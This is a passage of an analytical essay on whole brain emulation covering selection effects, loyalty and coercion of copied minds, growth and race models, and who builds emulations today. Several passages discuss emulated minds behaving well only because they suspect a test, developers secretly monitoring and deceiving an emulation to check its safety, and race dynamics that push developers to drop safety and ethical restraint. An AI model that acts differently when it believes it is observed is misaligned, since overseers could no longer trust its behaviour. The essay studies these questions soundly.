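If scanning destroys the brain and the emulation may not work, early volunteers will tend to be people who accept large risks. After the scan, an emulation that tries to improve itself by altering copies has to create many damaged versions of its own mind. Emulations that find this horrifying will tend to stop, which leaves the work to those that mind it least. A fast, careless programme would suit emulations selected in these two ways, and they might give little thought to whether their values were changing.

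The filter after the scan is the more convincing of the two, because it follows from the work itself. The effect of dangerous scanning depends on who the donors are. Hanson, in *The Future of Slavery*, expects them to be high earners at the peak of their careers, who would have to be bold to give up so much. The donors that Nectome hopes to recruit are terminally ill and have much less to lose. A developer could also start from the preserved brain of someone who died years earlier. People willing to risk their own lives can also still care about the lives of others, as firefighters do. Enthusiasm for uploading also seems to overlap with worry about dangerous AI, so some volunteers may be unusually cautious. Nobody has measured how strong any of these effects would be.

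Developers may not wait for better candidates in any case. Shulman (2012), in *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?*, points out that a business or state that waited for stable, trustworthy emulations could lose an enormous advantage to competitors that used productive but unstable ones.

### Contracts instead of loyalty

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson agrees that copying would be very valuable but doubts that owners would need workers devoted to a superorganism. He thinks property rights, contracts and trade could secure most of the same gains. Before copying itself, an emulation could agree that the copy will start with certain resources and that its life will end when it can no longer pay for its computer. Farmers have long lived on similar terms, since they starved if they couldn't get enough food from their land. There would be some selection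 for people who accept such deals peacefully, but much less selection than a superorganism would need. Emulations would also want property rights to protect them from theft or enslavement by strangers, and extending those rights to copies of the same person should take little extra effort.

This is a good reply on loyalty, but it doesn't show that developers would lose little by following ethical norms. A copy that runs out of money may no longer accept the deal an earlier version made. The owner must then either let it live, which gives up some of the gain, or delete it against its will. Hanson's contracts would let a developer do without superorganisms, but a developer willing to enforce them would still have an advantage over one that wasn't.

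He also argues that a workforce made from one version of one mind would innovate less. Suppose one copy spends a year learning tax law while another learns to design bridges. There may be no known way to merge what they have learned into a single mind. An owner who always returns to one central version would then have to discard much of this learning, and the version that does best on average may be much worse at tax law than the specialist.

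Shulman's scheme could still work if the owner kept a separate saved state for each trade. Hanson expects that all the workers in a range of tasks might be copies of one intensely trained emulation. However, the tax lawyer and the engineer will have had different lives, so their values may have diverged too. The owner can prevent this by resetting them often, but each reset erases whatever they have learned since the last one. Hanson is therefore right that the scheme has a drawback, which would be greatest in research, where workers most need to build on what they have recently learned.

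Hanson's other objection is that shared values take substantial resources to maintain. He reads Shulman as assuming that a mind's values are like a small file, which takes almost no resources to store and copy. But in a brain, values may be mixed up with everything else. Evolution and culture have already made people fairly good at working in loyal teams, so pushing loyalty further could weaken other traits, such as mental agility. Hanson also observes that values are well integrated within one organism or firm, but much less so across a species or a nation.

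The comparison with firms and nations is weaker than it looks, because their members were never identical and managers can't restore them from a backup. The argument that loyalty is hard to check is stronger. Shulman wants developers to read loyalty directly from the emulation's software, but a developer could build a working emulation without understanding how it thinks. The developer would then have to infer loyalty from behaviour, and a clever emulation might behave well because it suspected a test.

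### Whether coercion would pay

Owners might also try to get more work from emulations by frightening them. Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes an economy in which emulations, which he calls ems, work long hours for near-subsistence wages. He expects them to be free of hunger, pain and sickness, and suggests they could have excellent entertainment and a comfortable retirement. In a June 2016 review, Bryan Caplan asked why owners wouldn't use hunger, pain and the threat of death to motivate ems. He also asked why owners wouldn't copy the most "robot-like" people they could find, meaning humble workaholics who serve their employers without complaint.

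In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson replied that most people in history have not been slaves, even when competition was fierce. He argued that threats of pain seem to help only with the most routine physical work, and that employers usually use other means to get creativity, careful thought or initiative. He thinks the best guide to emulations is the few hundred most productive people alive today, and nobody gets their best work by torturing them.

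Caplan argues that this evidence comes from workers who can quit, and who would do so if threatened, so it doesn't show how threats would affect people who can't leave. He gives the example of Soviet nuclear scientists, who worked in fear of execution and built a bomb quickly. He attributes the low output of Soviet and Nazi labour camps to their purpose, which was to crush enemies rather than to produce things.

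Caplan is right that the usual research on motivation doesn't cover captives. But the nuclear scientists are a single case, and they also had stolen American designs and enormous state resources. Their success shows that frightened people can do excellent technical work, though it doesn't show that fear improved their work.

Caplan (2016) argues that copying would let owners find out how much a worker can do. Historical slave owners who didn't know what each slave could do often had to offer rewards as well as threats, because an owner who threatened to execute every slave below the 90th percentile of output would have to kill 90 percent of them. Caplan imagines an owner who makes a few dozen copies of a worker, gives them life-or-death incentives, and sees how much they achieve. The owner then demands the same from every other copy, under threat of horrible pain.

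This could work well for jobs like processing invoices, where the owner can count the output. It would be much harder to use on a researcher. If forty copies search for a better model of memory and one succeeds, the owner still doesn't know how long the next discovery should take. Improving emulations is mostly research like this.

The speed of emulations would make them even harder to supervise. Peter McCluskey, in a comment on Caplan's post, calculates that if a human owner checked on the workers once a day, ordinary emulations would experience three or four years between inspections. He compares them to sailors on the longest voyages of past centuries. The fastest managers might experience millennia between inspections. Owners could appoint emulations as overseers, but those overseers would have to be reliably loyal without a human watching. Large-scale coercion would therefore depend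 on solving the problem of loyalty that Shulman and Hanson disagree about.

In *The Future of Slavery*, Hanson distinguishes full control, in which the owner directs every action and often threatens pain, from looser arrangements that historically let slaves make many of their own decisions and keep some of what they earned. Full control suited mines, galleys and cotton fields. Owners tended to use looser arrangements for domestic slaves and for complex jobs that needed judgement, and debt left people with more freedom still. Since most work in an emulation economy would be complex, Hanson expects full control to be inefficient for most of it.

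Hanson's review contains mistakes, however. It says slaves made up about 10 percent of the population in the American South. The economic historian Bradley Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, puts the share at 25 percent in Tennessee and up to 57 percent in South Carolina. Hansen also points to well-developed credit markets that helped people buy slaves, whereas Hanson had suggested weak credit markets as one possible reason why owners didn't let slaves buy their freedom through debt. If credit was plentiful, Hanson's other explanation, that full control was especially productive on plantations, looks better. So coercion can be very profitable where work is easy to monitor, and a society that permits it may end up with a great deal of it.

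Hanson also argues that the first volunteers would come from a world that forbids slavery. *Caplan Debate Status* adds that because early scanning would be destructive, the first people scanned would either expect decent treatment or have to be killed against their will. Volunteers would therefore have some bargaining power before the scan, but their emulations couldn't enforce the bargain afterwards without help. A more serious weakness, which Hanson concedes, is that if the law allowed slavery, a single productive slave could supply the copies for an entire industry, no matter how many other people refused.

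Copying the most docile people would avoid many of the costs of coercion. Caplan (2016) argues that docile slaves are more profitable because their owners don't have to spend resources frightening them. This assumption was behind many of his objections when he checked five pages of *The Age of Em* at Hanson's request. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson counted 12 real disagreements and traced half of them to Caplan's belief that emulations would be like robots. Hanson replied that the most productive people he knows are nothing like robots, and asked Caplan to cite evidence.

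The evidence on docility is mixed. In the research Hanson reviewed, docile people tend to be more agreeable, which helps in most jobs, but also more neurotic, which hurts, and less open to new experience. Buyers in the American South paid more for slaves guaranteed not to run away, which suggests that they valued obedience. Caplan probably goes too far in expecting emulations with hardly any human personality. But an owner needs only one very able, fairly obedient person to emulate, and there are billions of people to choose from.

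Much of the exchange concerns profit rather than speed. Caplan says that workers' ability to quit greatly affects how employers and workers divide the proceeds. A slave might earn more for an owner than a free worker would while producing less. This advantage should shrink as copying drives wages down. A commenter on Hanson's review of slavery points out that if a free emulation earns only 0.1 percent more than its computer and electricity cost, an owner who spends that difference on guards gains nothing. The advantage would be largest early on, when a developer had the only emulated engineers and could keep the full salary an engineer would earn. It could spend that money on more experiments, so refusing to pay emulations might help a developer pull ahead even if frightening them didn't.

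Caplan doesn't think emulations would be conscious, so he calls the future he predicts a great outcome, with humans rich and nobody hurt. Bradley and Saad consider such confidence unreasonable. On current evidence, they would give an emulation like Emma at least a 50 percent chance of being conscious and having morally important interests. They also think it unreasonable to give less than a 1 percent chance that her interests matter about as much as a human's. With so many copies, even a 1 percent chance would make the expected harm enormous.

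### Safety work that mistreats emulations

In Bradley and Saad's story, OpenMind often mistreats Emma to make her safe, whereas the arguments so far suggest that developers mistreat emulations to make money or to improve them faster. Bradley and Saad list ten ways OpenMind plausibly wrongs her: creating her, destroying her, making her suffer, deceiving her, brainwashing her, watching her, exploiting her, confining her, stunting her abilities, and giving her no say in the rules she lives under.

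OpenMind does some of this for commercial reasons. It resets Emma to her most productive states. For bureaucratic work, it finds she does best when she believes she has just woken from a nap after a pleasant holiday. It also splits research problems among copies that exist only long enough to report an answer. OpenMind is using Shulman's methods on Emma without her consent.

Others come from trying to make sure she won't harm people. OpenMind exposes her to betrayal, bereavement and social exclusion to find out whether she would still behave well after misfortune. It repeatedly attaches fear and anxiety to unwanted thoughts until she stops having them, and it gives her an aversion to examining her own values. If she knew she was being watched, she might behave well only until her release, so the company watches her secretly and lies to her about where she is.

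Several of these wrongs would be difficult to remove without weakening the safety tests. The company could pay Emma and store her copies instead of deleting them. But if it told her which situations were tests, it couldn't easily learn how she would behave when she thought nobody was testing her. Bradley and Saad don't claim that ethical safety work is impossible, and they say Emma's story is not a prediction.

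Safety work on this scale could also be slow. OpenMind lets Emma's abilities grow only in small steps and reverses any improvement that comes too quickly. This stage of her training takes just under two years, or about 10 million subjective years for Emma. The company then releases her to a limited group of customers while it tests large numbers of interacting copies for another 10 billion subjective years. A kinder developer that skipped most of these tests might well reach the market first. A developer with no regard for emulations improves them faster if it uses that freedom to run Shulman's experiments, but it could just as easily spend years interrogating them.

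OpenMind's obvious excuse is that if it took the time to treat Emma well, a less ethical company could capture the market and treat its emulations even worse. Bradley and Saad answer that a company that reasons this way helps create the race it fears. If every company does so, each will mistreat its emulations because it expects the others to. If they all refused, the pressure would ease. They also think the leading company has a special duty not to start such a race, though they admit that the ethics of technological races are difficult.

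This is a fair answer to a company seeking permission to ignore ethical norms. It is less reassuring as a forecast, because it doesn't deny that decent treatment would cause delay, and the pressure to ignore the norms eases only if nearly everyone refuses to. Hanson doubts they would. In an online Q&A that Afflictor's *A Few Places Will Let Ems Go Wild* reproduces, he expects most places to proceed slowly, with commissions and small trials, while a few let emulations spread freely, perhaps through neglect, and quickly grow to dominate the world economy.

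## Growth and race models: what a lead would do to takeoff

Hanson's forecast that a few permissive places would come to dominate the world depends on how fast an emulation economy could grow. At today's growth rates, a country that regulated emulations more strictly than its neighbours would take decades to fall far behind, and could loosen its rules before then. If economies doubled every few weeks, it might have only a year or two to do so.

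### Where doubling times of weeks come from

Shulman cites Hanson's formal growth model for the claim that an emulation economy could double every few weeks. But Hanson's online draft of that model gives a doubling time of about 18 months. Hanson gets the estimate of weeks from two rougher methods, one based on past growth and the other on factories.

Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, adds machine workers, such as emulations, to a standard growth model. Output $Y$ depends on general technology $A$, labour $L$, ordinary computers $M$ and all other capital $K$:

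$$Y = A L^{\alpha} K^{\beta} M^{\gamma}, \qquad L = H + U$$

Here $H$ is human labour and $U$ is the labour of machines that can replace human workers. The exponents measure how strongly output depends on each input. The human population grows slowly regardless of the economy, but investors can build as many machine workers as they find profitable, and each one costs less as computers get cheaper.

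With constant interest rates, output settles into a steady growth rate

$$g = \frac{g_A + \tilde{\alpha}\, g_H + \tilde{\gamma}\, d}{1 - \beta - \tilde{\gamma}}$$

where $g_A$ and $g_H$ are the growth rates of technology and the human population, and $d$ is the rate at which computer prices fall. Until machine workers are worth building, $\tilde{\alpha} = \alpha$ and $\tilde{\gamma} = \gamma$. Afterwards computers take over the role of labour, so $\tilde{\alpha} = 0$ and $\tilde{\gamma} = \alpha + \gamma$. Hanson sets $\alpha = 0.25$, $\beta = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.02$, with technology growing by 1 percent a year, the population by 1.5 percent, and computer prices halving every two years (so $d \approx 0.347$). The growth rates before and after are

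$$\frac{0.01 + 0.25 \times 0.015 + 0.02 \times 0.347}{0.48} \approx 4.3\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{0.01 + 0.27 \times 0.347}{0.23} \approx 45\%$$

In one growth model, the economy's doubling time falls from 16 years to 18 months. Labour gets cheaper as fast as computers do, and extra output can pay for extra workers, who produce still more.

The result is sensitive to its assumptions. If all the exponents are 20 percent higher, the doubling time falls below six months. If customers insist on human service in some jobs, so that $\tilde{\alpha}$ falls only to 0.05, the doubling time rises to 27 months. In another version Hanson tries, where technology improves with experience, lowering $\tilde{\alpha}$ from 0.25 to just 0.24 removes the steady growth rate, and growth keeps accelerating. So the model allows doubling times of weeks but doesn't predict them.

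The estimate that output could double in weeks comes partly from history. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) fits two million years of world output with three periods of steady growth. Output doubled every 224,000 years among hunters and every 909 years among farmers. Industry's doubling time is 6.3 years, although the world hasn't fully reached that rate and still takes about 15. Each new period grew roughly 150 to 250 times as fast as the one before. Another jump of that size would cut the doubling time to between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks.

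That range is far too narrow. Hanson also fits the data by adding four growth periods together, which gives only about 9 percent more squared error and puts the next doubling time anywhere between two and a half weeks and four years. The data also include only three past jumps, and one of them compares animal brain size with human population size. In the abstract of a later version, Hanson wrote that the history "weakly suggests" a new period of very fast growth, which is about as much as it can support. A commenter on *Does economic history point toward a singularity?* who had built a formal model of long-run growth doubted that fancy mathematics adds much to verbal argument when the data are so bad.

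Hanson's arithmetic is also imprecise in places. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he concludes from past growth accelerations of 60 to 250 times that an economy which now doubles every 15 years could double in a week to a month. Dividing 15 years by those numbers gives three weeks to three months.

The argument from factories is better because it explains the jump. According to *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, a post on Hanson's blog, factories can already double physical capital in a few weeks to a few months. The economy grows much more slowly because new machines need new workers, and people take decades to raise and train. If factories could make the workers too, the whole economy might double every month or so. Economists call this an AK model, in which output is proportional to capital, so capital that reproduces itself grows exponentially. However, the economy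 can grow only as fast as its slowest essential input allows. A chip factory takes years to build, and an emulation economy would need a great many chips.

Running emulations faster than people adds little to this growth, since a faster emulation needs proportionally more hardware. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson instead credits the growth to factory-made labour, stronger competition and the greater importance of computers. He usually assumes competitive markets with little regulation, so the book describes what happens when hardly anyone enforces ethical norms on copying. He also assumes that other kinds of AI will be less than halfway to human ability when emulations arrive. That assumption already looks doubtful in 2026. If other AI takes over most jobs first, fast growth could start without emulations, and the first emulation developer would be selling labour in an economy where it was already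 plentiful.

### Overtaking a more regulated country

Suppose one country forbids developers to delete emulations or experiment on them without consent, and another allows both. Shulman argues that the first country's rules would hold back its economy, and that the second, with an economy doubling every few weeks, could soon have most of the world's economic and military power. Governments that foresaw this might abandon their rules. If they didn't, the less regulated country could spread its values as it grew, including by force, and with a large enough lead it could disarm everyone else.

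He adds that a country of superorganisms might be more willing to fight. If each of two powers could destroy the other in a first strike but was certain to lose 90 percent of its own population to retaliation, people who care about their own survival would be deterred. Emulations who regard deletion and replacement as routine might not be, because they could restore the dead from saved states as soon as they had built new computers.

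Faster growth leaves less time to respond. If one economy doubles every 15 years and another every 12.5, the faster one needs 75 years to double its size relative to the slower. With doubling times of 12 and 10 weeks, which differ by the same proportion, the faster economy needs only 60 weeks.

But this assumes that ignoring ethical norms raises the growth rate. Some of the gains, such as those from restarting workers at their peak, would raise productivity only once. Suppose restarting made workers two and a half times as productive. In an economy that doubles every 12 weeks, that equals about 16 weeks of growth, so a careful country that started four months earlier could match it. Only gains that keep accumulating, such as better training methods, would let a country pull steadily further ahead.

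Hanson and Shulman argued about this in 2008, during an online debate between Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that was later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013). Hanson said emulation is no more winner-take-all than most technologies that displace competitors by lowering costs. He said firms and nations would adopt it because it was profitable, and that talk of a race could create the conflict people feared. Shulman answered that peace was possible but would require either treaties backed by inspection or trust in the leader's motives. He also doubted that any American or Chinese president who understood the technology would leave it in private hands. A nationalised project would take its ethical norms from the state, even if the firm had promised its volunteers something different.

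The economist James Miller, who joined the debate, described the race as a prisoner's dilemma. The American and Chinese militaries might both prefer that each side proceed slowly and carefully, but each would do better by taking large risks whatever the other did. Miller was writing about safety norms, but the same incentives apply to ethical norms if breaking them saves time.

Hanson is right that useful technology usually spreads, but that doesn't help a country whose own laws forbid it to use what it has learned. Shulman's argument depends on this case. Shulman allows one exception, a world authority strong enough to control the competition. Hanson reaches a similar view in his IEEE Spectrum article, saying that a ban on cheap machine workers would soon create an unruly black market unless it were harshly enforced worldwide.

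### How long a head start would last

The following numbers are invented. A constrained developer starts 26 weeks early and doubles in size every 12 weeks. An unconstrained developer starts later, at the same initial size, and doubles every 10 weeks. If $t$ is the number of weeks since the second developer started, their sizes as multiples of that initial size are

$$C(t) = 2^{(t+26)/12} \qquad \text{and} \qquad U(t) = 2^{t/10}$$

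The constrained developer is about 4.5 times as large when its rival begins. They draw level when the exponents are equal:

$$\frac{t}{10} = \frac{t+26}{12} \;\Rightarrow\; 12t = 10t + 260 \;\Rightarrow\; t = 130$$

So the unconstrained developer catches up after 130 weeks, or two and a half years, and 60 weeks later it is twice as large. More generally, a head start of $L$ weeks lasts

$$t^* = \frac{L\, d_U}{d_C - d_U}$$

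where $d_C$ and $d_U$ are the two doubling times. The answer depends heavily on the difference between them. If the constrained developer doubled every 11 weeks instead of 12, its lead would last five years. If it doubled every 20 weeks, the lead would last six months.

By week 130 each developer has doubled 13 times. By Hanson's figures, world output doubled about nine times in the hunting period and fewer than eight times in the farming period. He expects the emulation era to last only a year or two before something else changes. A developer that started first but grew slightly more slowly could therefore stay ahead for the whole period these models describe.

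Leaks from the unconstrained developer could preserve the constrained developer's lead for longer. If the constrained developer learned its rival's training methods after a year and could use them without breaking its own rules, both would then double every 10 weeks, and it would stay about 2.5 times as large. It would gain nothing if the methods worked only for a developer that keeps deleting or injuring emulations. If the unconstrained developer instead stole enough knowledge to halve its rival's head start, it would catch up in 65 weeks.

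Hanson thinks leaks would be common. He doubts that the first project to emulate a person could be much more than a year ahead, because news of a success would attract enormous investment and there are probably few approaches to try. He also thinks the first team to succeed may not be the first to sell emulations, and the first to sell may not be the first to make them really cheap. This is a reason to separate the claim that the least constrained developer succeeds first from the claim that it improves fastest.

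At Hanson's own growth rates, however, a year's lead is large. In that year a developer would grow by a factor of 20 if it doubled every 12 weeks, and by about 4,000 if it doubled every month. Hanson's partial answer is that the fast growth wouldn't begin at once. The first emulations would be too expensive to compete with people, and regulators and customers might take months or years to accept them. Rivals would have that time to catch up, so the important lead is the one a developer still has when emulations become cheap.

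A shortage of chips would change the example more than leaks would. The AI 2027 forecast, which *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* uses for its estimates, projects that the world's stock of AI computing power will double about every ten months. That is an eightfold increase over 130 weeks, but each developer in the example grows more than 8,000-fold. To make up the difference, developers would have to take chips from other users or get a thousand times as much work out of each chip.

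If each developer could get only its existing share of new chips, their computing power would grow equally fast. The constrained developer would start with 4.5 times as many chips, so its rival would need to get 4.5 times as much from each chip to catch up. If chips went to the highest bidder, the shortage could help the rival instead, because a developer whose workers produce more per chip can afford to pay more for each one.

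### The race to be first

These examples treat each developer's ethical norms as fixed. Developers might also drop their norms because they fear losing. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, studied a similar problem for safety precautions in a race to build AI. Their model has few parts:

- There are $n$ teams. Each has a capability $c$, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and $\mu$, with every value equally likely.
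- Each team chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest $c - s$ wins.
- The winner's project succeeds with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster.
- A team gets 1 if its own project succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and $1 - e$ if a rival succeeds. Enmity, $e$, is 0 if the team doesn't care who wins and 1 if a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

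A high $\mu$ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$ raises its chance of winning by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and beating a rival instead of losing to it is worth $se$. But the team had a $1/n$ chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has added $\varepsilon$ to the risk of disaster. In equilibrium the gain and the loss balance:

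$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n} \;\Rightarrow\; s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

or complete safety if that comes to more than 1. More teams and more enmity therefore make everyone less careful. As $\mu$ approaches zero, precautions disappear.

Information makes matters worse. If all capabilities are public, the best team needs only enough of a margin to discourage the second-best. When they are separated by a gap $\Delta$, the leader chooses $s = \Delta/e$, so a close race is a dangerous one. Setting $\mu = 2$ in the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues gives these chances of disaster:

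| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, $e = 1$ | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, $e = 1$ | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, $e = 0.5$ | 0% | 19% | 23% |

However, adding teams can reduce the danger when skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. If enmity and $\mu$ are both low, making all capabilities public can also be safer than letting each team know only its own.

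When the race model is applied to ethical restraint instead of safety, developers lose an important reason to hold back. In the original model, a careless winner may suffer the disaster along with everyone else, so even a selfish team takes some precautions. A developer that mistreats emulations harms them rather than itself. Unless something else penalizes the developer, it loses nothing by dropping all restraint, and any enmity toward rival teams is enough reason to do so.

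Conscience, law or angry customers could restore the brake. Let $r$ be a developer's restraint, and suppose that winning with no restraint costs it $k$, with smaller violations costing proportionally less. If no team knows any capability, the same reasoning as before gives

$$r = 1 - \frac{e}{k} + \frac{\mu}{n}$$

kept between 0 and 1. With two developers, $e = 1$ and $\mu = 2$, both show full restraint if $k = 1$ and none at all if $k = 0.5$. A moderate penalty might therefore achieve very little, while one twice as large could stop the mistreatment.

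Armstrong and colleagues also give every team the same preferences, so their model leaves out the claim about unscrupulous developers. Suppose one developer always shows full restraint and the other shows none, which gives the second a one-point bonus. With $\mu = 2$, the careful developer wins only if it is more than one point more capable, which happens one time in eight. With $\mu = 10$, it wins about 40 percent of the time. So a lack of scruples is a large advantage if emulation mostly needs experiments that careful developers refuse to do, and a modest one if it mostly needs good neuroscience. We can't tell from the model which is true.

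Caring about emulations can also increase enmity between developers. A developer that expects its rival to torture emulations has more reason to want to win, and might relax its own rules to do so.

### Which technology is ready last

The scan, the functional model and the computer may not be ready at the same time. In his 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, Hanson expected computers and scanning to be good enough within a few decades but thought the functional model might take longer. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute based on joint work with Shulman, Salamon also names computational neuroscience as the most likely bottleneck.

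The order matters because it determines the hardware overhang, which is the computing power already in place when emulation first works. If computers are ready last, the first emulation will barely run on the most expensive machine available. If the functional model comes last, computers may have improved for decades by then, and the first successful developer could run many copies at once.

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, generated 100,000 scenarios from his own estimates of how fast each technology would advance. Computing was ready last in 56 percent of them, neuroscience in 35 percent and scanning in 8 percent. But when he used a different record of past computer prices, neuroscience came last in 51 percent and computing in 32 percent. He warns that these figures depend heavily on the model, so we can't use them to settle which order is more likely.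 They are more useful for working out what would follow from each order.

If computing is the last technology to mature, Sandberg expects plenty of warning, because working emulations of small animals would show that the method is sound before anyone could afford a human one. If neuroscience comes last, success could be sudden, perhaps after years in which most people had dismissed the field. If scanning comes last, developers might make many emulations from very few brains. Sandberg also estimates that a million dollars could initially run at most one human emulation if computing comes last. In the other cases, the number is usually below a thousand but reaches the billions in some scenarios.

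Shulman explains in the 2008 debate why an overhang could favour the first developer. Let $s$ be the number of researcher-years already spent on improving emulation, $h$ the developer's stock of hardware, and $e(s)$ the number of emulated researchers that each unit of hardware can run. (This $e$ has nothing to do with enmity.) If emulations do the research,

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = h \cdot e(s)$$

In the simplest case, efficiency rises in proportion to past research, so $e = ks$ and knowledge grows exponentially. With ten times as much hardware, knowledge doubles ten times as fast. If each discovery is harder than the last, growth slows, and if discoveries become easier, it accelerates until some other limit stops it. Shulman thinks a large stock of hardware could set off an explosion of improvements before rivals could respond.

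Hanson objects that a developer good at making emulations needn't be good at making them cheaper, and that anyone with money can invest in research. The developer also loses rental income when it assigns an emulated engineer to work on the next model, so that labour isn't free. Shulman replies that at first only the leader knows how to make emulations cheaply, so it gets far more research for its money than anyone else. This reply is convincing as long as the leader keeps its methods secret. But Hanson also expects the easy improvements, worth several factors of ten, to run out quickly, and if he is right, the explosion would be short.

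Eckersley and Sandberg conclude that emulation would probably be safer if it came sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. A developer that could run only a few slow emulations couldn't quickly replace a country's workforce, so its rivals and government would have time to react. They also think, less confidently, that scanning brains before neuroscientists fully understand them may be safer. There would then be more emulations at the start, and presumably less chance of a few people's copies filling the whole economy.

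Current estimates of computing needs suggest that there is little overhang today. Running a human emulation in real time would take 10,000 to 40,000 H100-class AI chips. At 20,000 chips each, all the world's AI computing power at the end of 2026 could run about 2,000 emulations. If computing power kept doubling every ten months for another decade, it could run about eight million. Eckersley and Sandberg's argument is therefore strongest for a very early emulation, which nobody is close to building.

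A gradual arrival would also give people time to start a race. Miller imagines a first emulation that runs at a tenth of human speed on hardware that is very expensive to rent. It would be useless as a worker, but everyone would expect later ones to be fast and cheap. He suspects that governments would then spend trillions on crash programmes, years before emulations had much effect on the economy. Slower computers would delay the takeoff, but not necessarily the pressure to drop ethical norms.

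### Turning four years into four thousand

Salamon gives an optimistic reason to care about leads. The United States built a nuclear bomb four years before any other country. If an emulation project had the same lead and its emulations ran a thousand times as fast as people, she says, they would have four thousand subjective years to design careful safety measures.

The multiplication is correct, but a thousandfold speed is unlikely at first. Even if the hardware allowed it, a single emulation would need about 20 million H100-equivalent chips, half of all the AI computing power in the world at the end of 2026. Hanson does expect a thousand times human speed to be typical, but in a mature emulation economy. If the first emulations ran at five times human speed, four years would become 20, enough for a good research programme but not for a civilisation to develop. At the speed of the Fudan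 brain model, four years would become 12 days.

The lead might also be shorter. If Hanson is right that leaks would keep rivals within about a year, fivefold speed gives the leader only five extra years of thought. Developers could make up for slow emulations by running more copies, but a thousand people thinking for four years can't do everything that one person could do in four thousand, because some problems have to be solved in order.

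Fast thinkers would also have to wait for physical processes. An emulated engineer who designs a new chip at a thousand times human speed still needs a factory to make it, and if that takes three months, the engineer waits 250 subjective years. These delays would slow mathematics and software much less than biology or manufacturing.

Hanson also expects minds to become inflexible with experience and to stop being competitive after a few subjective centuries, so one emulation could not work for the whole four thousand years. The project would have to replace its researchers or keep restarting them from earlier saved states, and decide what to do with the old ones. A constrained developer could retire them at low speed, which Hanson thinks would be very cheap, and keep most of its computers for research.

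## Who builds brain emulations now and who could afford a human one

In 2026, brain emulation developers are mostly university laboratories, research institutes and a few small companies, unlike the developers in these growth models, who can draw on whole economies. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and probably fewer than 5,000 if we include overlapping work in neuroscience and computing. Spending specifically on emulation is probably in the low tens of millions of dollars a year. A human emulation would cost billions, so most of today's developers couldn't build one without a much richer backer.

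### Public and non-profit laboratories

The most complete work so far is on fruit flies. In 2024 FlyWire, a Princeton-led consortium, published the first connectome of a whole adult fly brain, with about 140,000 neurons. Software did most of the tracing, but *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) reports that correcting its mistakes for the first version took 33 person-years. The 21 million microscope images came from Davi Bock's laboratory. According to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026), Bock now wants to make the same high-speed imaging available across biology.

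A second fly map followed in September 2026. *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) credits it to Google, partner laboratories and Janelia, a Virginia research campus of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private charity. The map covers about 166,000 neurons in a male fly and includes the ventral nerve cord, which works roughly like a spinal cord. The Russian-language article *10 лет, 166 000 нейронов и 125 млн связей* (2026) says the project took about ten years and that even a brain this small still needs a lot of manual checking. Biologists at Janelia prepared and imaged the tissue, and Google's software rebuilt the neurons from the images. IBTimes Australia's *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain* reports that both teams say neither could have finished alone.

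Anyone can download the result. *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026) describes how hobbyists soon used the fly's wiring to play Doom, park cars and trade Bitcoin. Mineault found that most of these demonstrations didn't run a full loop from the senses to movement. The fly that played the video game Beat Saber had trained on a single track and couldn't play any others. But the episode shows that an open map gives its makers little lead over others.

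The Allen Institute in Seattle is a non-profit that gets most of its money from the Fund for Science and Technology and shares its data. It helped lead the mapping of a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, partly with money from IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. The *State of Brain Emulation 2025* website (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the largest densely reconstructed piece of mouse brain. It contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, and makes up less than a 400th of the brain. The largest human sample is also about a cubic millimetre, which is less than a millionth of a human brain.

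E11 Bio, another non-profit, makes tools for mapping brains. Its protein barcodes give each neuron its own colour under the microscope, so software can match the pieces of a neuron it has lost track of. Zanichelli and colleagues think organisations like this and specialised start-ups may suit large engineering projects better than academic laboratories do.

None of these groups needed ethical approval to cut up a fly. They need it for some work on mice, depending on who funds it. The next whole brain to be mapped will probably be a zebrafish larva's. *O cérebro de uma mosca foi mapeado por completo* reports that researchers are combining the larva's wiring with the molecular types and activity of its neurons, a combination no one has for a whole fly brain. The law starts to matter at this stage because the EU's animal research rules cover larvae that can feed themselves.

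### The Chinese simulations

Chinese groups are strongest at running large models. Fudan University's brain simulation used 14,000 graphics chips, so a university can already get as many chips as a human emulation might need, although the simulation was far simpler than a human emulation would be.

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit institute with government support, built BAAIWorm, which joins a model of the roundworm's nervous system to a simulated body. The body's movements change what the worm senses next. BAAIWorm reproduces basic movement and is among the best models of a whole animal. However, its connections stay fixed, so the worm can't learn, and it isn't a copy of any particular worm.

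Both groups have published their work, and Zanichelli and colleagues thank Fudan's Jianfeng Feng and the academy's Lei Ma for their help, so neither group seems to be hiding its work from foreign rivals. We can't infer from this whether other groups are hiding theirs. Neither project did much that ethics rules would restrict, because worms have no legal protection and the Fudan team scanned its own leader in an ordinary MRI scanner.

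### Eon's virtual fly

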